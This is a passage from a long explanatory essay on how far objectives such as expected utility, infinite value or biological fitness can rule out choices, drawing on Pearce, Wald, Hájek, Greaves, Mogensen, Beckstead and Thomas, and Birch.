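When C is at (4, 4), it lies below the line from A to B, so the sliding line always leaves the triangle at A or B, or along the whole edge between them when *p* is one half. When C is at (6, 6), it lies above that line, and the sliding line leaves the triangle at C when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. At *p* = 0.4, the sliding line is parallel to the edge from B to C, which drops 2 for every 3 it goes across. At *p* = 0.6, it is parallel to the edge from C to A, which drops 3 for every 2.

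The general proof starts with any undominated option and the region above and to the right of it, where results are better in both states. No mixture lies in that region. The region and the set of mixtures are both convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. The separating line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region. It therefore corresponds to two non-negative weights, which can be scaled to add up to 1. Those weights are a belief under which nothing beats the option. The same argument works in more dimensions when there are more than two states.

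De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, sketch another proof using a game between nature and a critic. The critic chooses an alternative to maximise the expected gain over C, and nature chooses the belief to minimise that gain. If nature moves first in the original example, it sets *p* to one half, and the critic gains 5 − 4 = 1 by choosing A or B. If the critic moves first, tossing the coin gains 1 in either state. By the min-max theorem, the two orders of play always give the same gain. So if every belief has an alternative that beats C, a single alternative, possibly a mixture, beats C under every belief.

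### Wald's theorem and beliefs that nobody holds

Statisticians had a closely related result decades earlier. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered procedures for making a decision from data. Each procedure has a risk, or expected loss, in every possible state of the world. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk for some prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the states before seeing the data. Wald proved a complete class theorem, which says that under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution has no higher risk in any state. A statistician can therefore consider only Bayes solutions without having to accept a higher risk in any state.

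Wald's comparison allows ties, which matter when someone claims to be certain. Suppose the government could also choose D, a badly administered minimum wage that helps 10 if employers can pay and harms 2 on balance if they cannot. If *p* is exactly 1, D ties with A and is optimal, so it is not strictly dominated. But A weakly dominates D, because A is never worse and is better if employers cannot pay. In finite problems, an option avoids weak domination exactly when it is optimal under some belief that gives every state a positive probability. A person can therefore defend D only by claiming to be certain that employers can pay.

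In *Complete Class* (2018), abramdemski argues that Wald's theorem gives a better reason to use probabilities and expected utility than the money pump does. The money pump argument relies on losses from trades that nobody may ever offer, whereas the complete class argument identifies an improvement in the decision a person actually faces. A commenter objects that a decision's being optimal under some set of weights does not show that anyone used those weights to make it, and abramdemski largely agrees.

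A choice may be optimal under a belief that the chooser never held. Wald's own minmax rule, for example, uses no probabilities and picks the option whose worst case is best. In the original example, the worst case is 0 for A and for B, 4 for C and 5 for the coin toss, so the rule picks the coin toss. The coin toss is also optimal for someone who thinks *p* is one half. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that people who follow Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and yet always choose as if they were maximising it.

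### Knowing only how someone ranks the outcomes

Pearce's lemma requires exact utilities. Suppose the figures for A, B and C are sums of money one person might win, and that the person's utility is the square root of the sum. C is now worth 2 for certain. A and B are each worth 3.16 in one state and nothing in the other, so the coin toss is worth only 1.58 in each state. C is no longer dominated, and it is the best choice when *p* is one half. More generally, making a person more averse to risk can add to the options that some belief supports but never removes any. De Oliveira and Lamba prove the same for sequences of choices.

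If a critic knows only that the person prefers more money to less, even a version of C that pays 1 in each state is defensible. For example, if sums of 0, 1 and 10 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, and *p* is one half, A and B each have an expected utility of 0.75 and C has an expected utility of 1. The critic can still rule out an option that pays −1 if employers can pay and 9 if they cannot, because B pays more in both states and so has a higher expected utility under any utility function that increases with money.

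Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, concluded that Bayesian equilibrium can explain "almost anything", even though it seems much more demanding than Pearce's requirement. Pearce's requirement lets players be wrong about each other, whereas in a Bayesian equilibrium each player maximises expected utility given their own information and the strategies that the others actually follow. Ledyard considered games in which the prior probabilities are given and positive. He showed that any strategies that are not dominated can form an equilibrium if one changes the spacing of each player's utilities, without changing the order in which the player ranks outcomes. Leaving the priors open as well could only make it easier to fit behaviour.

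An observer who knows neither the utilities nor the beliefs cannot tell which options are dominated, so even the ban on dominated options rules nothing out. *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (Zambrano, 2004) proves that any sequence of actions is then consistent with the theory. Its example is a person who sometimes carries an umbrella. Utility is 1 for carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. If the person gives rain a probability of 3/4 on each day they take the umbrella and 1/4 on each day they leave it, every choice is optimal. The beliefs need not respond to the weather, so the person could expect rain and carry the umbrella every day through a year of sunshine.

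### How evidence narrows the choice

Such a person would be ignoring the evidence, and most critics would object to that rather than to the arithmetic. That objection is hard to turn into a formal restriction. *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley, 1993) reviewed how far rational learning restricts people's beliefs and behaviour in the long run. According to Zambrano, the version published in 1998 shows that learning by Bayes' rule excludes very little. Even if an observer knows everyone's utilities, any pattern of undominated actions can result from Bayesian learners who optimise.

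The minimum wage example shows why. Suppose the better compromise is available, and a study that identifies the true state 80 per cent of the time reports that employers can pay. By Bayes' rule, this result multiplies the odds on that state by four. A supporter of the top-up needs *p* to be no more than 0.4 after the study, so must have started with *p* at one in seven or lower. If three independent studies of the same quality all report that employers can pay, the supporter must have started at about 1 per cent or lower. More studies with the same result would make the position less plausible, but only evidence that rules out a state altogether could make it impossible.

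The same evidence narrows the choice of policies much more when starting beliefs are limited. Suppose everyone accepts that *p* was between 0.3 and 0.7 before the first study. Before that study, an official could defend any of the three measures. After one favourable study, *p* must be between about 0.63 and 0.90, and the official can defend only the minimum wage. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) gives a general method for working out which behaviour is possible in a game under explicit restrictions on what players may believe. When all players move once and simultaneously, the method finds exactly the behaviour that could occur in some Bayesian equilibrium that respects those restrictions.

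Zambrano finds a restriction on beliefs that would limit the umbrella policies a person could justify. Suppose the person thinks that the order of wet and dry days carries no information, and rules out no long-run frequency of rain at the start. Their forecasts must then approach the frequency they observe. With the utilities from the first umbrella example, the person should take the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, so if it rains on 60 per cent of days, they must eventually take it every day.

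Shared data can rule out combinations of choices even when each choice can be defended on its own. With the better compromise available, supporting the minimum wage requires *p* to be at least 0.6, and supporting the top-up requires it to be at most 0.4, so two officials with this objective and the same belief cannot support one each. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, consider a harder case, in which several people learn about two possible states from the same information, and the researcher knows neither their preferences nor what they learned. Suppose it is clear only that two officials would each prefer the minimum wage if employers could pay and the top-up if they could not. One then switches from the top-up to the minimum wage, and at the same time the other switches the opposite way. The first switch suggests that *p* has risen and the second that it has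 fallen. Common information cannot explain both switches unless *p* did not change and both officials were indifferent.

### Explaining a change of course

An observer who follows someone through several decisions sees more of their behaviour, but must also allow for information the person received between decisions. De Oliveira and Lamba assume the observer knows the person's utility function, and ask which sequences of actions the observer could explain with some stream of private information.

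In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project that needs two rounds of funding, costing 1 each. The project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Completing it yields 2 or −2, never starting yields 0, and stopping after one round yields −1 either way. If the executive had to fix a plan in advance, investing once and then pulling back would be strictly dominated by doing nothing. But an executive who heard good news before the first round and bad news before the second could invest and then pull back, acting sensibly at each stage. Pearce's lemma therefore excludes too much when applied to whole sequences of actions.

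To correct this, de Oliveira and Lamba consider advice that a person could follow while events unfold. The advice changes what the person was about to do, and it may depend on what they have done or intended so far, but not on what they will decide later. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" is unusable, because the executive does not yet know whether they will pull back. "Never invest" is usable, but it lowers the payoff by 2 whenever the project would have succeeded. A sequence is truly dominated if some usable advice improves on it in every state without making any other sequence worse in any state. Their main theorem is that a sequence is truly dominated if and only if no prior and stream of information can rationalise it.

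Their second example does rule out some behaviour. A firm must choose between two technologies, each suited to one of two possible future states. The suitable technology will pay 5 and the other 3, and waiting a period before choosing multiplies the payoff by δ, a number below 1. Waiting can therefore pay at most 5δ. Choosing immediately by coin toss pays 4 on average in either state, so no information can justify waiting if δ is below 0.8. If δ is 0.8 or more, waiting makes sense for a firm that thinks the two states equally likely and expects to learn the true state before it chooses. An observer who knows that the firm is rational and sees it wait can infer that δ is at least 0.8.

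The theorem can also exclude a sequence of actions when each action would be reasonable under some belief. Suppose a trip is worth 10 if it goes ahead, and a traveller can pay 5 for either a fully refundable ticket or a restricted one that refunds only half its price. Buying the restricted ticket is optimal only if the traveller is certain the trip will go ahead, since any doubt favours the refundable one. Handing it back for 2.50 is optimal only if the traveller thinks the trip will probably fall through. No information can lead a rational person from the first belief to the second, because a state with zero probability stays at zero under Bayes' rule. The traveller should therefore buy the refundable ticket, which is never worse and is strictly better if they would hand the ticket back. If the restricted ticket cost only 4, a rational traveller could buy it after good news and hand it back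 after bad news.

Rational choice also limits how often a sequence can occur, which an observer can test with data on many people. In the investment example, suppose a share *g* of executives pull back after one round and the rest complete the project. If they had all stayed out, those who pulled back would each have saved 1, and the others would each have given up at most 2. Staying out would therefore have been better on average if *g* − 2(1 − *g*) is positive, which means *g* is above two thirds. A share that high is inconsistent with rational choice under this utility function, although each executive's behaviour would be easy to justify on its own. In the example about waiting, the share of firms that wait and then choose one particular technology cannot exceed 3 − 2/δ, which is one half when δ is 0.8 and about 78 per cent when δ is 0.9.

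These limits assume that each person receives separate news. If all the executives had read the same encouraging report and later the same discouraging one, they could all have rationally invested and then pulled back.

The theorem about single sequences does not need that assumption, but it does require that people receive the same news whatever they do. Under that condition, no information could justify paying for a medical test whose only value is what it reveals, because the patient would learn the result anyway. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the theorem to cases where people's actions affect what they learn. A patient can then have a good reason to pay for the test, so an observer must know how the patient could have obtained the information before calling the payment irrational.

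## When the objective fails to rank the options

An objective excludes a policy by giving some alternative a higher expected utility. A constant utility function excludes no policy, because it gives every option the same expected utility. Some objectives that people sincerely hold, such as gaining eternal life or making the whole future go well, can also leave every option tied or impossible to compare.

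### Infinite value

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God. On his account, salvation has infinite utility and every other result has some finite utility. If *p* is the probability that God exists, trying to believe is worth

*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (a finite amount) = ∞,

while declining to try is worth only a finite amount. The size of *p* makes no difference provided that it is above zero, so the argument seems to bind even people who find God's existence very unlikely.

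Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, accepts Pascal's premises for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus a finite amount, which is infinite. Trying to believe only if a lottery ticket wins has the same expected utility. Even someone who goes for a beer or takes up devil worship has some chance of ending up a believer. Every act therefore has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's objective justifies all of them equally.

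The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act that makes salvation most probable. This rules out the coin toss, but it adds a principle that Pascal never stated. It also ignores how good the infinite prizes are. Hájek compares an eternity of superb cognac with an eternity of mediocre coffee. If both are certain and have infinite total utility, Schlesinger's principle gives no reason to prefer the cognac.

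In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) replaces single utilities with relative utilities, which are ratios that compare two options against a third. With an ordinary life as the baseline, salvation can be infinitely better than a fortune, while an even chance of salvation is half as good as certain salvation. The coin toss then ranks below trying to believe. The drawback is that no single number measures how good an outcome is.

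A further repair uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include many sizes of infinity. The first infinite number is ω, and ω/2 is smaller than ω, so if salvation is worth ω, the coin toss is again worse than trying to believe. But salvation is no longer the best possible outcome, because ω + 1 is larger than ω, and ω² is infinitely many times larger. The surreal numbers also include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Someone who sees infinitely many possible gods and no reason to favour any of them might give each a probability of 1/ω. Salvation then contributes ω × 1/ω = 1 to the expected utility, and an ordinary pleasure could outweigh it.

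Hájek thinks every version of the wager faces the same difficulty. Adding to salvation must make no difference if it is the best possible outcome, but halving the chance of salvation must make a difference if tossing a coin to decide whether to try to believe is worse than trying. He sees no way to represent a utility with both properties. A finite utility would serve Pascal's practical purpose better. If trying to believe means losing 1 unit of utility when God does not exist, and the least convinced person puts the probability that God exists at one in a million, a reward of a million units is enough.

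The difficulty matters less to someone who does not share Pascal's theology and only wants a ranking of acts. But under the repaired objectives that keep salvation infinitely valuable, no finite gain can make up for lowering the chance of salvation by even one in a trillion, at least for anyone whose probabilities are not infinitesimal. These objectives also violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out for infinite utility. Hájek, however, has denied that rationality requires continuity.

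Infinite totals cause a similar problem even when no one person receives an infinite reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered people who want to maximise the total good in the universe. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy lives, the total is infinite or undefined. Saving a child does not change that total, so the objective gives no reason to do it.

The natural reply is to add up the differences that an act makes. Hájek describes a rule from Peter Vallentyne, under which one act is better than another if its running total of utility is higher from some time onwards. By this rule, eternal cognac at 2 units an hour is better than eternal coffee at 1, and saving the child is better if nothing else changes. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many such methods let people who can affect only a finite part of the universe reason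 as if nothing else existed. They add that improbable physical scenarios in which an act has infinite predictable effects remain unsolved. For example, Vallentyne's rule gives no verdict if an act puts the running total one unit ahead in odd years and one behind in even years.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Suppose the objective is to save as many lives as possible, and a donation to a reliable charity will save 1,000. A stranger offers to use the same money to save 10³⁰ lives in a distant part of the universe. If the donor gives this a probability of 10⁻²⁰, paying the stranger saves 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, ten million times as many as the charity. A more sceptical donor might say 10⁻⁴⁰, but the stranger can then promise 10⁵⁰ lives. Unless the donor's probability falls at least as fast as the promised number of lives rises, some promise will save more lives in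 expectation than the charity.

This objective ranks the options, but the ranking depends on which stories the donor has heard and whether their probabilities are nearer 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. There is hardly any evidence about which probability is closer. A second stranger could reverse the ranking by promising 10⁴⁰ lives if the donor refuses the first stranger.

Hájek's tie can also arise when every outcome has finite utility, if utility is unbounded. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible value of *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. Any act that has some chance of leading to this gamble, and no comparable risk of loss, also has infinite expected utility.

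Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem also arises outside expected utility theory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

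Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it approves of trading any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, and timid if it rejects some small reduction in probability however much the prize increases. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always more than make up for a slight fall in probability. A chain of such trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero, with each prospect better than the one before. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. A theory can avoid being either timid or reckless only by giving up transitivity and denying that the last prospect is better than the first.

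A timid version of expected utility theory needs an upper limit on utility. Suppose *x* extra years have a utility of *x*/(*x* + 100), which never reaches 1. The fifth ticket offers 100,000 years and has an expected utility of about 0.9940. The sixth offers a million years, but its expected utility is about 0.9939, so the person stops at the fifth. The objective now excludes the ruinous swaps, but the stopping point depends on the constant 100. If the constant were a million, the person would stop at the ninth ticket.

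Beckstead and Thomas object that timidity makes a choice depend on things it cannot affect. If the total value of lives has a limit, the importance of helping hundreds of millions of very poor people can depend on how many good lives once existed in remote galaxies. Buchak's rule, which reweights probabilities, avoids recklessness only if utility is bounded. If the donor squares the stranger's 10⁻²⁰, a promise of more than 10⁴³ lives is still enough.

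Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But whether an outcome falls below it depends on how finely one describes outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but each exact way those years might go is far below it. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider ignoring the best and worst tails of the whole distribution, except to break ties. This rule doesn't depend on how finely one describes outcomes, but it gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.001, a probability of 0.0011 of saving one person beats a probability of 0.0009 of saving a billion.

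In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that people can set formal decision theory aside when values become huge. Someone who does this may choose sensibly, but the choice then rests on their judgement about when to stop calculating rather than on the stated objective.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

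Ordinary acts can be hard to rank even without infinite or astronomical values. James Lenman argued in 2000 that if an act's rightness depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right, because most of those consequences lie far in the future.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) uses the example of helping an old woman across a road. This slightly delays both people, and then everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a different child as a result, and that child's actions will affect others for centuries. One cannot expect these effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, their total is typically about 100 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The remote effects could easily outweigh the benefit to the woman.

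Greaves replies that the effects can still cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and the benefit to the woman makes helping her the better option. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

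Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle is inconsistent if applied without restriction. For example, the probability that a book from an unfamiliar shelf is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are a list of colours. Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions that nobody has fully worked out. She argues that some version must be right, since medical statistics depends on similar assumptions, and that the dictator stories are a clear case where it applies.

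In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, the reasons on each side are specific and asymmetrical, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, which save children's lives. Saving children may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain natural resources or speed up invention. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

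In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares buying malaria nets with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500, while an average wish costs about $7,500. If only the direct benefits count, nets are clearly better. But Mogensen cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Nobody knows whether buying nets raises or lowers that risk by such an amount, and the effect could matter more than all the children saved.

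### When the probabilities cover a range

Someone this uncertain may be unable to justify any exact probability. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities represent such a person's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out.

Suppose a donation to nets does 1 unit more direct good than the same donation to wishes. The long-run effects of nets add 6 units if they are favourable and subtract 6 if they are not. If *q* is the probability that they are favourable, the expected advantage of nets is

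1 + 6*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 5.

If the evidence supports any value of *q* from 1/6 to 5/6, the advantage ranges from −3 to +5. The donor knows the objective and can do the arithmetic, but still needs a rule for choosing when the probability functions rank the options differently.

| Rule | A policy is permissible if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | no alternative has a higher expected value under every function | both permitted |
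| Best under some function | it has the highest expected value under at least one function | both permitted |
| Restrictive | no alternative has a higher expected value under any function | neither permitted |
| Supervaluational | it is best under every function; if it is best under only some, the answer is indeterminate | indeterminate for both |
| Maxmin | its lowest expected value is at least as high as any alternative's | depends on the baseline |

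The range of differences alone does not determine which policy maxmin selects. If wishes are worth 0 under every function, nets could be worth as little as −3, and maxmin selects wishes. If nets are worth 0 under every function, wishes could be worth as little as −5, and maxmin selects nets.

Mogensen favours maximality because it does not require a preference between options when the probabilities support none, though he claims only that nobody can rule it out. When there are three options, maximality can permit more than the rule in the second row. For example, the government's first compromise is never better than both the minimum wage and the wage top-up, whatever the probability that employers can pay. But if that probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, neither rival is better than the compromise throughout the range, so maximality permits it. If the government can also toss a coin to choose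 between the rivals, maximality forbids the compromise, because the toss is better at every probability.

Adam Elga found a problem with permissive rules that resembles the money pump. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to $10, so maximality permits someone to decline the first and then the second, even though accepting both would guarantee a $5 gain. Defenders of maximality must say either that two individually rational refusals can be irrational together, or that a rational person may give up a guaranteed gain.

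Maximality still excludes some policies in the charity case. Paying twice as much for the same nets is worse at every value of *q*, provided the waste has no unclear long-run effects of its own. But the objective no longer supports the usual argument for nets over wishes, and Mogensen expects the same for other leading health charities. He concedes that he cannot prove the evidence leaves so wide a range, and relies on intuition instead.

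DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem is worse than in the donor's calculation, which lists the possible effects, because many consequences of an act have never occurred to anyone. Including them requires a model of the missing possibilities, and almost nothing determines what that model should be. DiGiovanni concludes that people who give weight to every consequence cannot compare the expected values of their strategies. It is hard to say how poor someone's understanding must be before this conclusion follows, since people also make everyday choices without having thought of every consequence.

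### Ways to recover a verdict

If the long-run arguments were symmetrical, *q* would be one half and nets would be better by 1 unit. Greaves rejects this symmetry for population size, because inconclusive arguments do not make two possibilities equally probable. Symmetry is more plausible for effects nobody has thought of, unless experience suggests that newly discovered effects tend to count against one kind of charity.

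A donor can also insist on an exact probability. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Lewis argues that complex cluelessness consists of having best guesses that further investigation could easily change. On this view, the donor should act on the current guess but may have good reason to study the question first. Lewis suggests that research into how population size affects technological progress may improve the estimate for nets more than another study of child mortality would. Each donor then gets a verdict, but donors can still disagree, since one who sets *q* at 0.4 should fund wishes and one who sets it at 0.5 should fund nets.

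Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that a range is as arbitrary as the exact number it was meant to replace. Nets are better whenever *q* is above 5/12 (about 0.417). If the bottom of the range is 0.42, every rule in the table requires nets. If it is 0.41, the first four rules no longer do, and what maxmin recommends again depends on the baseline. Someone who cannot justify a single value of *q* may find it just as hard to justify choosing 0.42 over 0.41. Carr proposes that people should instead be uncertain about which exact probabilities the evidence supports.

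Ignoring improbable outcomes does not remove Mogensen's worry about extinction, because extinction may be fairly probable even though a donation changes its probability only slightly. To remove the worry, the donor would have to ignore tiny changes in probability, and if a billion people did that, they could together ignore a large change.

Greaves notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people make these choices without paralysis. This may show that donors worry too much, or that conflicting reasons do not explain their worry. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of trying to estimate its effect on global welfare.

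A related proposal is to bracket, or leave out of the comparison, the effects about which one is clueless. In the charity example this leaves only the direct benefit, so nets are better by 1 unit. But the donor has then replaced the objective of doing the most good overall, and must decide which effects to group together. Suppose the donor is confident that a larger population would do 3 units of harm by clearing land, but has no idea how it would affect invention. Bracketing all the long-run effects together favours nets by 1 unit. Bracketing only the effects on invention favours wishes by 2, because the harm from clearing land still counts.

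## Fitness as an objective: which measure and which constraints

When fitness is the objective, how much it rules out depends on which of several measures a biologist uses and on which traits were available to the organism. Fitness seems like it should rule out a great deal, because offspring are easier to count than the effects of a donor's gift on the whole future, and natural selection has no moral ideals to dispute.

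### The charge of tautology

Critics have long complained that "the fittest survive" rules out no possible outcome. If "fitter" just means "left more offspring", then whichever moths in a wood leave more offspring, dark or pale, were the fitter ones. Karl Popper, who objected to Adler's psychology because it could explain every case, once thought that the theory of natural selection was close to a tautology, but he withdrew that opinion in 1978.

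In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a propensity, a disposition an organism has whether or not it shows. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never touches water. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has five children, the twins were still equally fit, because they had the same dispositions in the same surroundings. On this account, an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. The fitter of two organisms can leave fewer offspring through bad luck, so "the fitter one left more" is no longer true by definition.

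It is still close to a truth of probability theory that a fitter type will usually spread in a large population. More specific claims could easily be false. For example, a biologist who says that dark moths are fitter on sooty trees because birds overlook them can test this by putting moths of both colours on such trees and counting how many of each the birds eat. But a biologist who infers the moths' propensities to survive and reproduce only from which colour spread, and then uses them to explain why it spread, has fitted the objective to the result, as Shah did for the twitching robot.

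### Measures that disagree

The expected number of offspring can also wrongly predict which type will spread. Consider two types of annual plant that breed true, in a place where good and bad years are equally likely. Each plant of the risky type leaves 3 offspring in a good year and an average of 0.2 in a bad one, while each plant of the safe type leaves 1.1 every year. The risky type has the higher arithmetic mean, (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6. But growth compounds from year to year. One good year and one bad year together multiply the risky population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, or about 0.77 per year. This is the geometric mean, and it is lower than the safe type's 1.1.

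Over 20 years the safe type grows nearly sevenfold. With ten good years and ten bad ones, the risky type shrinks to 0.6 per cent of its starting number. Its expected number after 20 years is about 12,000 times the starting number, but that average comes almost entirely from rare cases with many good years. The risky type needs at least 13 good years to outgrow the safe one. The chance of this is about 13 per cent, and the chance of outgrowing the safe type falls towards zero over longer periods.

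The geometric mean matters here because the weather affects every risky plant at once. If conditions varied by plant instead, with half of the risky plants on good ground and half on bad ground every year, a large population of them would multiply by 1.6 each year and overtake the safe type. A risky plant's expected number of offspring is 1.6 in both cases, so which type will spread cannot be predicted from that number alone.

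Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, treat both answers as cases of one concept. They define fitness as the long-run average rate at which a type would grow in a given environment. For plants like these in variable weather, this is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is about −0.26 for the risky type and 0.10 for the safe one.

Biologists also differ over whether selection maximises the number of offspring in a lifetime, *R*₀, or the rate of population growth, *r*. Suppose females of one type have two daughters at age one and then die, while females of another type have three at age two and then die. The late breeders have more offspring in a lifetime, but their numbers grow by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73, each year, while the early breeders' numbers double.

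Crowding eventually limits any population's growth, and which type wins depends on how it does so. If crowding kills only newborns, the late breeders win. Their numbers rise until only one newborn in three survives, and at that point each early breeder leaves an average of only two-thirds of a surviving daughter. If crowding lowers survival equally in every year of life, the early breeders win. Their numbers rise until half the animals survive each year. A late breeder has to survive two years, so she leaves an average of only 3 × ¼ = 0.75 daughters. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit Mylius and Diekmann with first showing, in 1995, that evolution can maximise either quantity, depending on how crowding acts. A biologist who chose the measure after seeing which type won could call either outcome optimal, but evidence of which animals crowding kills would determine which measure applies.

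### Counting relatives

An organism can also affect how many offspring others have. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a measure called inclusive fitness to account for this. It starts with the number of the organism's own adult offspring, excluding the effects of its neighbours' help or harm. It then adds the organism's effects on the number of offspring its neighbours have, each multiplied by the organism's relatedness *r* to that neighbour. (This *r* is not the growth rate.) In ordinary cases relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

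Hamilton's rule follows from this measure. Selection favours a behaviour if

*rB* > *C*,

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and *C* is the number the actor gives up. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more gains 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If it does the same for a cousin, it loses 0.625. Self-sacrifice is therefore compatible with the objective, but not on behalf of just anyone.

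The calculation requires that a biologist can credit each offspring to one actor, and that an effect depends only on that actor's genes. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, uses alarm calls to show how the second condition can fail. Suppose a call gives a listener three extra offspring on average, but only one if the listener also calls and so reveals its own position to the predator. The benefit then depends on the listener's genes too. This dependence becomes very small if a mutant is only slightly more likely to call. If the usual type never calls and the mutant calls with probability 0.01, a listener gains an average of 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 offspring. If the listener has the same mutation, the chance that both call reduces this gain by only 0.01² × 2 = 0.0002.

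Critics such as Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson regard inclusive fitness as obsolete because other measures predict changes in gene frequency exactly and under wider conditions. Birch grants that it is a limited predictor but defends it as a standard for judging which evolutionary changes were improvements. Eyes and other complex traits evolve through many small changes, so the standard must apply to a whole organism at every step. Inclusive fitness is a property of an organism, unlike the growth rate of a gene, which may predict the next few generations well. Inclusive fitness also assumes small differences, which suits traits that evolve slowly through small changes. Birch adds that having this standard does not show how often organisms meet it.

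### Four claims about maximisation

Four years earlier, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguished four claims that biologists may mean when they say that selection maximises fitness.

| Whose fitness | At a stable equilibrium | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average | The average is at a maximum | Selection pushes the average upwards |
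| Each individual's | Every organism has the fittest trait available to it | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

The two claims about equilibrium also hold in reverse: a population in the state described must be stable.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows that a population's average fitness can be at its maximum even when most individuals are not as fit as they could be. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, those with no copy are vulnerable to it, and those with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose their relative fitnesses are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Under random mating, the gene settles at a frequency of one in nine. Average fitness is then 0.91, the highest that any frequency of the gene can produce. Yet only about 20 per cent of people have exactly one copy, because two parents with one copy each can also have children with no copy or two.

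A social dilemma has the opposite result. Suppose each organism in a population of cooperators leaves three offspring, but a lone defector among them would leave four. In a population of defectors, each leaves one, and a lone cooperator would leave none. Defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, so they take over. Each organism then has the best trait available given what the others do, but average fitness has fallen from 3 to 1.

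Average fitness can fall when several genes interact, even if each organism's fitness does not depend on the traits of others. Offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm the offspring that inherit it. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which two genes affect fitness and the population settles far from any maximum of average fitness.

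Average fitness can fall, as in these examples, without contradicting R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" from 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from the separate average effects of genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out any fall. But George Price explained in 1972 that it covers only the part of the change that would have happened if the genes' average effects had stayed the same.

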